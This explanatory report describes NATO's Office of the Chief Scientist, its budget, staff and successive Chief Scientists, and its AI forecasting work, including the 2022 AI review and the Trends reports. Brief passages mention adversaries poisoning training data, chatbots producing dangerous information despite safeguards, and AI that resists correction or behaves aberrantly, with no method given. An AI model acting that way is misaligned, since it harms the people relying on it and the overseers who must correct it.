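# The Office of the NATO Chief Scientist and its role in alliance priorities on artificial intelligence

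## What is the Office of the Chief Scientist, and who has led it?

The Office of the Chief Scientist (OCS) is a small staff at NATO headquarters in Brussels that supports the NATO Chief Scientist. The Chief Scientist advises the alliance's political and military leaders on science and technology and chairs the board that governs NATO's research organisation. Four people have held the post since NATO created it in 2012. The current Chief Scientist, the Danish engineer Steen Søndergaard, took office in July 2025. In *NATO's Chief Scientist* (2025), a NATO Defense College interview from that November, he named artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology among the technologies likely to affect future warfare most.

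### The organisation around the office

NATO's main political decision-making body is the North Atlantic Council, where each of the 32 member states has a seat and decisions need consensus. Member and partner nations do defence research together through the Science and Technology Organization (STO), a subsidiary body of the Council that works under a charter the Council approved.

The Science and Technology Board (STB) governs the STO. Its members are from the allied nations, typically the officials responsible for their country's defence research budget and programmes. Other NATO bodies with an interest in research also send representatives, but only the national members can make decisions, according to *STO at a Glance* (2022), NATO's brochure for the STO's tenth anniversary.

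The Board reports to the Council through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors, according to NATO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026* (2026). The Military Committee is made up of the allies' chiefs of defence or their representatives. The Conference brings together the officials in charge of buying each country's military equipment.

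The Board sits above the scientific and technical committees, which choose and oversee the joint research, and three executive bodies with permanent staff. The figures in the table come from NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), which contains the STO's accounts and the opinion of the International Board of Auditors for NATO.

| Executive body | Location | Task | Source of money | Posts at end of 2024 (filled) | Expenses in 2024 |
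|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Chief Scientist (OCS) | NATO headquarters, Brussels | Supports the Chief Scientist as chair of the STB and as adviser | Common funding from the allies | 12 (9) | €6.9 million |
| Collaboration Support Office (CSO) | Neuilly-sur-Seine, near Paris | Supports the nations' joint research | Common funding from the allies | 52 (50) | €10.0 million |
| Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) | La Spezia, Italy | Does its own research, mainly at sea | Paying customers | 228 (148) | €32.8 million |

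The three expense figures add up to more than the STO's total of €45.2 million because they include the bodies' trade with one another, which was worth €4.4 million in 2024.

Only the centre in La Spezia is a laboratory in the ordinary sense. It has two research ships, and much of its work concerns autonomous vehicles that search for mines or submarines. In 2022 its biggest customer was Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance's future forces. National defence ministries, companies, universities and the European Union also bought its services.

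### Origins in the 2012 reform

At their Lisbon summit in 2010, NATO's leaders decided to reform the alliance's agencies. As part of that reform, NATO merged its Research and Technology Organization with the NATO Undersea Research Centre to form the Science and Technology Organization (STO), which began work on 1 July 2012 (NATO, *Science and Technology Organization*, 2023). NATO had created the Research and Technology Organization in 1998 by combining its Defence Research Group with an aerospace research group that the Hungarian-American scientist Theodore von Kármán founded in 1952.

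La Spezia and Neuilly already had research staffs before the merger, but the Brussels office and the post of Chief Scientist were new. They gave NATO one senior figure at headquarters who could speak for research in general. Previously, separate research bodies had their own heads, each based away from Brussels.

The STO's charter (C-M(2012)0046) makes the Board responsible for "unified governance" of NATO's science and technology. As part of that duty, the Board must write and update a long-term strategy for the whole field. In practice, the Chief Scientist's staff draft it. The OCS led the latest revision during 2024, and NATO (2025) announced the new strategy, which replaced one from 2018, in June 2025. The charter also requires the Chief Scientist to submit the STO's combined accounts to the Board and the auditors each year.

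### Three roles in one post

In its accounts, NATO describes the Chief Scientist as the "single authority" who leads the Science and Technology Organization (STO) as chair of the Science and Technology Board (STB), senior scientific adviser to NATO, and head of the Office of the Chief Scientist (OCS).

As chair, the Chief Scientist represents the Board before the Secretary General and the Council, and is responsible to the Board for coordinating NATO's science and technology programme. NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *KILLION Tom*, a biography of the second Chief Scientist, describes both duties. As adviser, the Chief Scientist is meant to ensure that senior decision-makers get relevant and timely scientific advice. The third role is managing a small staff.

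The Chief Scientist heads only the office in Brussels, so "single authority" overstates the power of the post. The CSO and the CMRE each have their own director and budget, and under the accounting rules that the STO follows, none of the three bodies controls the others. The national members make the Board's decisions. According to DIRS's *NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO)*, a guide for Belgian researchers, the Chief Scientist supervises the other two bodies from day to day to make sure they comply with those decisions.

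The Board's members, who are the heads of national defence research, also help choose the Chief Scientist, who chairs their meetings. They recommend a candidate, and the member governments make the appointment through the Council. When NATO (2025) announced Søndergaard's arrival, it gave his term as three years.

The office is small, even for an international secretariat. At the end of 2024 it had twelve authorised posts, four military and eight civilian, and three of the twelve were vacant. One branch prepares the Board's meetings, manages its documents and follows up on its decisions. The head of that branch serves as the Board's secretary, according to a NATO vacancy notice. Another team prepares the Chief Scientist's advice.

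The office spent only €1.3 million on staff in 2024. Almost all the rest of its spending, about €5.6 million, went on supplies and services. This part of the budget includes programme money that the Chief Scientist can direct, though the amount is very small compared with what the nations spend. Wells, who held the post that year, reported using it to build up young research fields, bring in knowledge from outside the STO and develop tools for tracking science around the world. The office's expenses had grown by more than a third from €4.9 million in 2023.

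### Who pays for the research

Most STO research takes place in the Collaborative Programme of Work, a set of joint activities that the participating nations staff and fund. The scientists are employed and paid by national laboratories, ministries, universities or companies, and they work on problems that matter to their own country's defence. A nation joins only the activities it finds useful. In return, it sees the results of work that other countries have funded, and it can test an idea jointly before investing heavily in it.

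Committees of national programme managers and specialists run the programme. In 2022 there were seven, covering vehicles, human factors and medicine, information systems, systems analysis, systems integration, sensors, and modelling and simulation. By late 2025 there were eight, which NATO regrouped in 2026.

NATO's *Science & Technology Organization*, an undated leaflet probably from 2019, puts the nations' spending on the programme at an estimated €500 million a year and NATO's own spending in support of it at €6.6 million, a ratio of about 75 to 1. The leaflet gives no method for NATO's estimate of national spending, so that figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Common funding has since grown. In 2024 the allies contributed just under €17 million to the OCS and the CSO together, which is still only about a thirtieth of the older estimate for national spending.

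A Chief Scientist who wants more research on a subject such as AI has to persuade the nations to commit people and money, because he cannot commission much of it himself. In November 2024, for example, Wells needed the Board's agreement to set up a standing pool of experts to help with advice. He sent the members a proposal under NATO's silence procedure, which meant the Board would have agreed to it unless someone objected within about two weeks. An objection would have sent the plan back for discussion. The pool's terms, which NATO (2026) recirculated with a later call for nominations, provide for NATO to pay experts who need payment, but the nations "remain in control of their subject matter experts' time" and can put their own work first.

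The model gives NATO access to far more scientists than it could employ. But the programme follows the interests of the countries willing to take part, which may not match what the Chief Scientist thinks is most urgent.

NATO's figures for the number of scientists in the network vary. A leaflet from about 2019 gives 6,000, the 2022 brochure more than 5,000, and the overview page, last updated in May 2023, more than 6,000 "actively engaged" scientists and over 300 projects. The 2026 vacancy notice gives more than 5,000 scientists and engineers in approximately 460 activities, and Søndergaard also spoke of more than 5,000 in his interview. Differences in counting seem a likelier explanation than real growth and shrinkage, though NATO gives no method for any of the figures. The rise from about 300 to about 460 is also hard to interpret, since the older number refers to "projects" and the newer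 one to "activities". The overview page also mentions 200,000 people, but this is the wider pool of expertise on which the network can draw, and most of them are not taking part in STO research.

### The four Chief Scientists

All four Chief Scientists had managed defence research for their own government or for NATO before taking office. None had made a career in AI research.

**Albert Husniaux (Belgium), July 2012 to October 2016.** Husniaux was a major general in the Belgian air force and an engineer with a background in mechanics, ballistics and aeronautics. *Retired Major General (Belgian Air Force), Albert Husniaux* (2022), his curriculum vitae, dates his term from 1 July 2012 to 1 October 2016. He spent much of his earlier career maintaining aircraft, helicopters and weapons, and he also taught. From 2009 to 2012 he was the last director of the Research and Technology Agency, which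 provided the staff for one of the two organisations that NATO merged. His main task as the first Chief Scientist was to make the merger work. When the American Society for Engineering Management chose him as its engineering manager of the year, NATO (2016) credited him with bringing the two predecessors together while the new organisation took on wider responsibilities.

**Thomas Killion** of the United States became Chief Scientist on 1 October 2016. He had a doctorate in experimental psychology from the University of Oregon. From 2004 to 2010 he was the US Army's chief scientist, responsible for a research strategy that looked more than twenty years ahead. In that job he also judged independently whether the critical technologies in a weapons programme were ready for the next stage. He then ran the Defense Department's biometrics agency for two years before moving to the Office of Naval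 Research. As director of technology there, he oversaw a substantial part of the Navy's science budget, but he had no comparable budget to direct at NATO in Brussels.

**Bryan Wells (United Kingdom), July 2019 to mid-2025.** Wells served for six years, the longest term so far. He trained as a chemist at Oxford and did three years of postdoctoral research there, but after joining the British Ministry of Defence in 1988 he worked mostly in policy. *Dr Bryan Wells*, a profile from the Alphen Group, a network of transatlantic security specialists, lists posts in the defence secretary's private office, in NATO policy, and as director of counter-proliferation and arms control from 2002 to 2008. He later headed the ministry's science policy, strategic research and international engagement. From 2016 to 2018 he also chaired a board much like the STB, the research and technology steering board of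 the European Defence Agency, through which EU countries cooperate on defence. When he took office on 1 July 2019, NATO listed his aims as getting research results used in decisions, making the programmes more relevant to the armed forces, developing new capabilities faster, and building partnerships.

**Steen Søndergaard (Denmark), since July 2025.** Søndergaard has worked more directly in research than Wells had. He studied telecommunications and electrical engineering at Aalborg University and spent more than twenty years at the Danish Defence Research Establishment, first as a researcher in sensors and electronic warfare and then as head of the sensor department. According to his official NATO biography, *Mr Steen Søndergaard*, he directed the Danish Defence Research Center from 2016 to 2025 and was also chief scientific adviser to Denmark's military procurement organisation and its national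 armaments director, so he knew one of the STB's two reporting lines from the national side. His three-year term began on 1 July 2025. NATO announced that his priorities as chair of the Board would be to increase the effect of research results across the alliance and to ensure that the STO's ongoing reorganisation delivered what the nations expected.

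## How does the office turn research into advice for NATO's leaders?

NATO's scientific advice starts with joint research by national scientists in the Science and Technology Organization (STO). A few analysts in the Office of the Chief Scientist (OCS) then combine the results with open sources and the judgement of invited experts. NATO's leaders receive the advice as a paper, a briefing or a published report.

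### From the laboratory to the Council

STO research comes in a few standard forms. An exploratory team spends about a year finding out whether a subject deserves a larger effort. If it does, a research task group may follow, usually for three years. The scientific and technical committees also hold symposia, workshops and lecture series.

The OCS's Science & Technology Advice Branch turns research results into advice. NATO STO described the work in an undated vacancy notice for an analyst in the branch. The analyst follows technology trends through STO reports, other parts of NATO and open sources, and writes about what those trends mean for policy. The analyst also helps organise workshops, some to spread research results and others to gather expert judgements for use in advice. Under supervision, the analyst drafts papers for the North Atlantic Council, the Military Committee and ministers'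 meetings, and speaking notes for officials up to the Chief Scientist.

The notice mentions a head of branch and two other analysis officers, so the branch has at least four posts. Candidates need three years' experience in science or technology and broad knowledge of military technology, but no expertise in AI or any other single field. The branch relies on the scientists in the STO's network for technical depth. The head manages "commissioned advice products", which could mean work that NATO's leaders request or work that the office orders from outsiders.

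To study open sources, the office built the Science & Technology Ecosystem Analysis Model (STEAM) with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCI Agency), which runs much of the alliance's information technology. STEAM uses AI to look for patterns in millions of journal articles, preprints and abstracts. In 2023 NATO called it "still a work in progress". It covers only English-language material, which limits its use for following Chinese or Russian research.

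Workshop results can go directly into written advice. In September 2023 the STO brought its scientists together with arms control experts to discuss the role of trust in verifying nuclear disarmament. It planned to use the outcome in a report by the Chief Scientist.

Another team, the Strategy & Policy Branch, supports the Chief Scientist as chair of the Science and Technology Board (STB). It drafts the Board's guidance to NATO's research community and oversees how the community carries it out, according to another undated vacancy notice, NATO STO's *Officer, Coordination and Outreach*. One of the branch's officers also coordinates the STO's contribution to NATO defence planning and compares research programmes across NATO, its members and other international organisations to find duplicated work. The STO Executive Coordinator Office, which is separate from both branches, prepares the Board's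 meetings.

The advice branch writes for NATO's leaders, while the strategy branch writes for the people who run research. If there were a gap in AI research, for example, the advice branch could warn leaders about it, and the strategy branch could draft guidance to ask the committees to fill it.

Much of the office's public advice appears in Chief Scientist Research Reports. Each brings together the work of several STO committees on one subject for decision-makers who will not read the original studies. The first covered the science behind integrating women into the armed forces, and NATO STO listed it among its advice to leadership for 2021. Four more came out in 2022, according to the STO's yearbook, *2022 Highlights*. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, autonomous technologies, special operations forces, and AI.

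### The August 2022 report on AI

*Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022) summarised STO research on AI from 2010 to 2021. The OCS published the report in August 2022, and Bryan Wells, then Chief Scientist, wrote the foreword. The report's stated purpose was to share the findings with the wider NATO community, including people with no technical background.

The material came from the STO's seven committees and from three programmes, on mines, submarines and the ocean environment, at its maritime research centre in La Spezia. Many activities touched on several subjects, but the report lists each under only the most relevant of seven headings. The review chapters describe 78 completed activities.

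| Area | Completed activities | Exploratory teams among them | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms | 4 | 1 | Machine learning helps analysts use text, images, video and speech together, but produces many false alarms on large defence data sets |
| Command, control, communications and computers | 7 | 2 | Several sources combined give better warning of a threat than one |
| Human-machine symbiosis | 9 | 3 | People and machines in a team should learn together, and the AI should be explainable |
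| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 28 | 5 | Machine learning is a promising way to handle conflicting data from several sensors |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 7 | 5 | Small investments in data analysis can bring large savings |
| Training, modelling and simulation | 16 | 5 | Training tools built into military equipment let soldiers develop skills close to the battlefield |
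| Unmanned vehicles | 7 | 5 | Central control of many vehicles will not cope where information is scarce |
| **Total** | **78** | **26** | |

These numbers are a poor measure of how much AI research the STO had done. The introduction gives no rule for deciding which activities were relevant, and the office included a wide range. It counted a group on connecting different nations' sensors and another on simulated test environments, though it says neither dealt with AI directly. It also counted a study of unmanned vehicles that ended in 2006, four years before the review period began.

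There is also less evidence than a reader might expect from the total number of activities, because a third were exploratory teams, which decided whether research was worth doing. Another 21 were meetings, workshops or lecture series. The rest were 23 research task groups and eight projects by the maritime centre. In the chapter on unmanned vehicles, where five of the seven activities were exploratory, Granak and colleagues acknowledged that there were few clear findings.

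#### The research gaps

The report ends with a long list of problems that future research might take up. Four of them recur throughout the chapters.

The first is explainability. Modern radars have to make decisions faster than a human operator can. A lecture series on "cognitive" radar, which adapts to what it observes, concluded that operators would not trust such a system unless it could justify its decisions. A 2018 meeting on combining sensor data added that people at different levels of command would need different explanations. The report found only limited efforts to provide such explanations.

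The 2018 meeting also warned that small changes to input data can make a deep neural network fail. An adversary could exploit this weakness or plant false material online for a system to learn from. A task group on analysing text, images and video had complained that there was too little research on making machine learning robust. When the office listed robustness as a gap, a follow-up group had been working on it since 2018 and was due to finish in June 2022.

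Labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer so that a system can learn from them, were scarce in almost every field, and nobody could say how much a given problem required. A group working on airborne infrared sensing thought that labelling enough data might be infeasible for many military uses. Another group used machine learning to create an opponent for simulated air combat, but it had no data on how a real opponent behaved and recognised that trainees might learn to fight the wrong enemy. Several groups suggested that nations share data or fill the gaps with simulated examples, although a later workshop cautioned that simulated data could introduce bias.

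Testing was harder still. Specialists who met in 2017 and 2018 could not see how to verify a system that keeps adapting, and judged that the code had become too large and complex for formal analysis. Participants in an earlier meeting on autonomy wanted designers to plan for testing the human and the machine as a team, since the two would have to adapt to changing circumstances together. The chapter on unmanned vehicles calls the verification and validation of autonomous systems "the biggest challenge".

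The list is a useful guide to what worried the scientists, but it is not a measurement. One entry reports a lack of research on how humans interact with autonomous systems, even though a chapter covers nine activities on human-machine teams. Presumably the office meant that there was too little such research, but it did not say how much would be enough. The STO returned to part of this subject in January 2026, when it released a task group's study of meaningful human control over military AI, as reported in GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The 2022 review had noted that "meaningful human control" had no agreed definition.

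#### What happens to a finding on the way up

Summarising can change what a finding means. A specialists' meeting that ended in 2020 recommended developing technical ways to clean data automatically, judge the credibility of sources and detect circular reporting, in which one claim arrives through several channels and appears to be independently confirmed. In the conclusions of the relevant chapter, this recommendation became a statement that AI methods lack these abilities, and in the executive summary, a statement that "current operational processes" lack them.

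The first claim is a proposal for research, the second is a judgement about technology, and the third is a judgement about how NATO's forces work. An official who read only the summary would get the third claim, which the meeting's conclusions, as Granak and colleagues report them, do not directly support. There are also smaller slips, such as the review dating the group on text, images and video to 2016–2020 while the bibliography gives March 2016 as its end date.

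The report has other limits, some of them acknowledged in the text. It summarises existing work and contains no new experiments. It adopts no common definition of AI, because the activities built on national research and used terms differently. According to a disclaimer, it does not represent the official position of NATO or any government. Its evidence stops in 2021, before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use, so its remarks on what "current" AI can do describe an earlier generation of systems.

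### The AI horizon scan

While preparing its review of past research, the office was also working on a forecast. In early May 2022, the STO and the NCI Agency began a "horizon scan" of AI with a workshop at the agency's premises in The Hague. More than 80 experts from defence research institutes, industry and universities took part, according to the NCI Agency's *NATO launches artificial intelligence strategic initiative* (2022). The aim was to understand AI's potential military effects and plan work that would preserve NATO's technological edge.

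The scanning method is named after Theodore von Kármán, who believed in bringing scientists and the armed forces closer together. Each scan covers the state of the art, the outlook for the next decade, military relevance and possible investments. FedScoop reported that NATO had already used the method for laser weapons, quantum technologies and 3D imaging.

After the workshop, experts from NATO and nine allied and partner nations continued the work. They examined defence uses of AI, including surveillance, missile defence, electronic warfare, drone swarms and cyber defence. They met again in February 2023, and the STO delivered the scan that year.

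NATO STO summarised the experts' work in a few paragraphs of its 2023 yearbook. The experts had considered how NATO could manage data and AI coherently through development, purchase and use, so that humans remained accountable. They were concerned about systems that are hard to trace or explain, are biased, or fail in unfamiliar conditions. They were also concerned about free data sets, cyber-attacks and adversaries who do not follow NATO's principles for responsible AI. They wanted more knowledge of AI across the alliance and better protection for AI applications.

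Much of this overlaps with the gaps in the 2022 review. The summary does not rank the risks, estimate their probabilities or record where the experts disagreed, which a leader deciding where to spend money would want to know. The full findings, which do not appear to be public, may well be more specific. Some people inside NATO heard more, because the experts later discussed their work with the STB, the Data and AI Review Board, a group on intelligence and surveillance capabilities, and several allied governments.

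### Advice the public can read

The office also works with outside institutions, and their studies can be easier to examine. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, partnered with the OCS on *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study of how adversaries might counter NATO's military AI over the next decade. It drew on open documents, interviews with experts, a closed workshop and future scenarios.

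At the workshop, participants ranked possible responses to an imagined attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomatic action and electronic warfare, and considered it politically unacceptable to set off a nuclear explosion for its electromagnetic pulse. Kunertova made seven recommendations to NATO's leaders. One was to agree on escalation thresholds and to delegate some command authority in advance, for cases where there is no time to consult. Another was to keep sensitive AI systems unexplainable to adversaries without weakening accountability inside NATO. The 2022 review had recommended systems that their users could understand, so NATO would have to manage both demands.

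The full text is public, including its reasoning and sources, but the workshop was off the record, so readers can see the ranking but not who took part or how they argued. The study appeared under the think tank's name, and the partnership with the office does not make the study's recommendations NATO policy.

The STO also offers public advice through its twenty-year technology outlooks. The latest, *Science and Technology Trends 2025-2045*, is written for senior leaders and a wider readership. It is less clear whether the Chief Scientist Research Reports are public. The cover of the AI review restricts it to NATO, allied government agencies, their contractors and other approved recipients. But a full copy is on the publishing site Issuu, and the STO said in its 2022 yearbook that it had put that year's reports on its website to reach more people.

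Checking the review against its sources is harder. Granak and colleagues describe three levels of access to the underlying studies. Anyone can read the open-access papers, but most of the studies are "NATO Unclassified", which despite the name means readers need a login available only to allied nations, STO partner nations and NATO staff. A minority have a higher classification. The STO's website lists basic details of these, such as the title, but readers must show a need to know before they can see the reports.

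NATO does not normally publish the advice closest to its decisions, which includes the papers that the advice branch drafts for the Council, the Military Committee and ministers, and the accompanying speaking notes. The subject of a briefing occasionally becomes known. For example, the NATO STO yearbook has one sentence on a January 2023 briefing that Wells gave the Military Committee on the military uses of synthetic biology and the opportunities and challenges it presents.

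## What has the office forecast about AI and autonomy?

The office makes its main public forecasts in three twenty-year outlooks, the Trends reports, which the STO published in March 2020, March 2023 and April 2025. The 2020 and 2023 reports rated individual technologies and ranked AI among the most disruptive, but warned that AI research might stall. In 2025 the office stopped rating individual technologies, at least in public, and instead described six broad trends, including a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. All three reports give much more space to unreliable or misused AI than to the possibility of people losing control of AI more capable than themselves.

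### How the office made the forecasts

*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) replaced a 2017 STO report and covered eight technologies, including AI, autonomy and data. It drew on published forecasts, workshops, national research programmes and the STO's technology watch cards, which are short notes by STO committees on how mature a technology is and what it could do for NATO or an adversary. At the launch, NATO's deputy secretary general, Mircea Geoană, said the report would "guide research at NATO and our Allies", according to NATO.

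*Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) is an update based on more evidence. It draws on more than 4,000 articles, books and other documents, a survey of scientists in the STO's network, and the office's STEAM tool. It also draws on an online game from February 2021, in which more than 200 people from the armed forces, government, research and industry worked in small groups to judge how new technologies might affect four imagined operations.

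The Science & Technology Organization (STO) released the latest report, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, on 9 April 2025, according to NATO. It lists nine contributors, two of whom had worked on the 2023 report. They used surveys of the STO's experts, two workshops held in 2024, the STO's own research programme, national strategies and think-tank reports. The office's staff analysed this material with some help from AI tools. A classified second volume contains recommendations on equipping NATO's forces.

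### The ratings for AI and autonomy

The 2020 and 2023 reports use the same three measures: impact, readiness and horizon. Impact is the expected improvement in a military capability, such as its speed, accuracy or cost. A "high" impact means an improvement of 50 to 100%, and a "revolutionary" one means more than 100%, or the ability to do something previously thought impractical or impossible. Readiness runs from level 1, where scientists have observed only the basic principles, to level 9, where a finished system has worked in real operations. The horizon is the date by which the authors expected the technology to be fully mature.

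| Area of AI | 2020: impact | 2020: readiness | 2020: horizon | 2023: impact | 2023: readiness | 2023: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms (2023: "advanced AI") | Revolutionary | 4 | 2030 | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or later |
| Applications | Revolutionary | 6 | 2030 | High | 5–6 | 2025–2030 |
| People and AI working as partners | High | 4 | 2035 | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2035 or later |
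| Countering an adversary's AI | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Revolutionary | 3–4 | 2030–2035 |

Between the two reports, the expected date for advanced AI moved back by at least five years, even though Reding and colleagues wrote that AI had evolved "rapidly and in surprising directions". Some of the change may be due to method, since the 2023 ratings relied partly on a new survey and used slightly different categories. The technology watch cards behind the 2023 report were current only as of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

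The ratings are informed opinion and less precise than they look. Reding and Eaton called their own definition of impact "somewhat subjective and imprecise". A single rating also covers a very wide field. "Applications" in the 2023 report include cyber defence, chip design, deepfakes and airspace control, which are unlikely to mature at the same time.

In their 2020 report, Reding and Eaton warned that AI might be heading for an "AI winter", a period of slow growth and disappointment like those that followed earlier waves of enthusiasm. They saw early signs that research was reaching a plateau. Reding and colleagues repeated the warning in the 2023 report and suggested that the next winter could come in five to ten years, between 2028 and 2033. They reasoned that people were finding uses for AI faster than researchers were improving the underlying methods.

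Reding and Eaton expected autonomous systems to mature by 2025 and effective teamwork between people and machines by 2030, and they expected both to have a revolutionary impact. They thought that swarms of cheap drones could overwhelm defences because shooting them down would cost more than launching them. They also thought that a crewed aircraft, ship or vehicle could direct several uncrewed ones.

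But they did not expect machines to take over whole missions soon. In the near term, they considered full autonomy practical only for simpler tasks, such as part of a helicopter supply flight. They expected systems that left the final decision to a person to matter more in the short and medium term. This is hard to reconcile with their expectation that autonomous systems would be "omnipresent" in alliance operations by 2025 and beyond, unless "autonomous" includes machines with fairly limited autonomy.

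By 2023 the war in Ukraine had shown how important drones had become. But Reding and colleagues repeated the 2020 report's complaint that uncrewed systems often increased the number of people needed and the mental load on operators, because the machines were not intelligent enough to reduce either.

### Why combinations matter

Reding and Eaton wrote that new technologies "rarely create an impact in isolation". They identified six combinations of technologies and expected the combination of data, AI and autonomy to disrupt the alliance most over the following ten years.

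The office argues that data collection, AI and autonomy make one another more useful. Cheap sensors and drones collect far more data than people can analyse. AI can turn that data into information a commander can use, but it needs large amounts of good data for training. A vehicle with AI on board can act on what it finds, and it collects more data as it moves. A force that has all three could therefore understand a situation and make decisions faster than its opponent.

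The combination also creates weaknesses. An adversary could feed false data to an AI system and mislead everyone who relies on it, or attack the network that connects the sensors, vehicles and commanders. Reding and Eaton added that more data and better algorithms would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

The argument is plausible, but it makes the ratings less useful because Reding and Eaton rated only individual technologies, not combinations. A planner who wanted to know when data, AI and autonomy would work well together had only the dates for the individual technologies, which ranged from 2025 to 2035.

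NATO has since dropped data from its list of EDTs because it considers the field mature, according to Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy discussions. In its 2025 report, the NATO Science & Technology Organization still expected AI to have its most revolutionary effects when combined with other technologies. One example was synthetic biology, where AI can help design drugs but could also help someone create a dangerous pathogen.

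### From separate technologies to six trends

The 2025 report has no chapter on AI alone and none on autonomy. Its six trends are:

- new areas of competition, especially space and cyberspace
- a race for AI and quantum superiority
- a revolution in biotechnology
- a growing divide over resources
- fragmenting public trust
- the integration of technology and dependence on it

Wells wrote in his foreword that NATO's leaders needed to understand the context of scientific developments as well as the technology. His successor, Søndergaard, named AI and biotechnology as priorities in a November 2025 interview, and two of the six trends cover the same subjects.

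The change let the NATO Science & Technology Organization discuss matters that a readiness level does not measure, such as who trains the researchers and who owns the technology. The organization expected the US and China to compete hardest over AI and quantum technology, with private companies driving the competition.

The STO called talent a "key battleground". It reported that the US had 60% of the world's top AI institutions and attracted most of the best researchers. But between 2019 and 2023 China overtook the US in highly cited publications in all five areas of AI research where the US had led, including machine learning and natural language processing. Citations measure influence among researchers, not whether an army can use the results. The STO still described the US as the leader in AI technology and innovation, and it advised like-minded countries to pool their expertise and resources.

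Progress in AI would also depend on large amounts of good data and the means to store and share them. The STO added energy and scarce materials such as gallium and germanium to these requirements, so an ally could fall behind in AI because of its power supply or trade relations.

The section on public trust covers the use of AI to spread false information. Generative AI makes such material cheap to produce and hard to recognise. The STO thought technology might help to combat it in the long term, but experts could not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. For the short term, it recommended better public communication, regulation and education. It also noted evidence that some obvious remedies can backfire. In recent studies, warning banners made readers distrust accurate information, and people who searched online to check a false story became more likely to believe it.

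The STO was concerned that NATO's forces might come to rely on private firms for critical capabilities. Commercial products are often cheaper and quicker to obtain, but adversaries can buy many of them too. A supplier could also use its position to make its customers more dependent, and heavy reliance on companies might leave allies vulnerable in a war with a major power.

#### The chart of impact and timing

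A chart in the 2025 report compares the six trends by their expected impact on NATO, on a scale from 0 to 10, and by when they will reach "full maturity", between 2025 and 2045. It also shows the frequency of the responses.

The newer estimates are much less informative about AI than the older ratings. AI and quantum technology share one estimate, which may not be accurate for either, since the NATO Science & Technology Organization describes AI as substantially more mature than quantum technology. It is also unclear what full maturity means for a trend such as declining public trust.

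Wilton Park described the scientist's job as giving a best estimate of how long each capability will take to mature. The public 2025 report includes some experts' estimate that quantum computing would be reliable by 2029, but no such estimate for AI or autonomy. The classified volume may be more specific.

### Reliability, human control and AI more capable than people

All three reports cover reliability. In 2020 Reding and Eaton described most AI applications as brittle and called for AI that could explain its advice. The office's 2022 review of AI research also identified this need. In 2023 Reding and colleagues listed many of the same weaknesses as the 2022 review, and added that users may trust a system too much because they cannot see its faults. By 2025 the NATO Science & Technology Organization was also concerned about chatbots that produced dangerous information despite their developers'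 safeguards.

Reding and colleagues wanted people to keep control of military AI, but they also described uses that would make this difficult. Reding and Eaton wrote that cyber defence systems would have to respond well before a human operator could understand an attack. They expected operations without direct human involvement in decisions to become more common, and thought that adversaries with fewer legal and ethical limits might automate every step from finding a target to attacking it. In 2023 Reding and colleagues called for "meaningful human control" without explaining how it would work at such speeds.

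According to the 2025 report, allied militaries require a human "in the loop" because AI is still imperfect, for example because it can be biased. This is a weak basis for a lasting rule, since the argument would no longer apply if better engineering removed the bias. There might still be other reasons for a person to make the decision, such as legal responsibility.

The STO discussed escalation only briefly in 2025. It warned that relying too much on AI for decisions could have "major unintended implications for battlefield escalation". It also reported experts' doubts about whether traditional crisis communication channels would be enough. It did not describe how a crisis might escalate or estimate how likely this was.

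The reports contain very little about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. In 2020 Reding and Eaton called human-level AI "a significant (and potentially impossible) technical challenge" and considered it unlikely within twenty years. Their appendix on AI opens with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. However, the quotation is about people overestimating their understanding of AI, and the appendix does not discuss that warning.

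The 2023 report includes a short imagined future, called a "conjecture card" and meant for use in discussions and games, in which general AI has surpassed human capabilities. Reding and colleagues also thought that chips modelled on the brain could put NATO and its adversaries on a path to general AI, "with attendant concerns about the long-term implications", but they did not say what those concerns were.

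In its 2025 report, the office devoted one sentence to artificial general intelligence, saying that its effects on research and development would be "even more revolutionary" than those of generative AI. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the body of the report.

The 2025 report and the earlier reports' appendices on AI do not discuss a system that resists correction or pursues its own aims. The closest they come is a short entry on "aberrant behaviour" in the 2020 and 2023 reports, which treats unpredictable AI as both a strength and a liability. The entry is in the section on adversaries, although NATO's own systems could also behave in ways nobody intended.

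### A critique of the 2025 report

*A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, makes three criticisms of the 2025 report that bear on AI: that its method is opaque, that it treats technology as an outside force acting on society, and that it neglects extreme possibilities such as artificial superintelligence.

The article is not a strong source. Its notes date the 2025 report to 2023 and mostly cite the executive summary. The author acknowledges using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for initial structuring and language. The criticisms may still be right, but they need checking against the report itself.

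The criticism of the method is justified. The NATO Science & Technology Organization describes its method in less than a page. It does not say how many experts answered the surveys, how it chose them, what it asked or what the AI tools did. The 2023 report had a chapter on methods and an appendix on its survey, so the public version has become less transparent.

The charge of technological determinism is much weaker. One of the 2025 report's key judgements is that geopolitical competition and scientific development will drive each other. The report also says that countries' choices about adopting and regulating technology will determine whether the gap between rich and poor grows. *A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* also faults the report for overlooking the need for specialised training in quantum computing, but training is central to the report's chapter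 on AI and quantum technology.

The criticism is correct about superintelligence, because the article does not explain how it might arise or what NATO should do about it. The article does recommend methods that could help the office examine the question, such as scenarios built around sudden change. The 2025 report advises leaders to consider several possible futures but does not develop any of them.

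### The forecasts in late 2026

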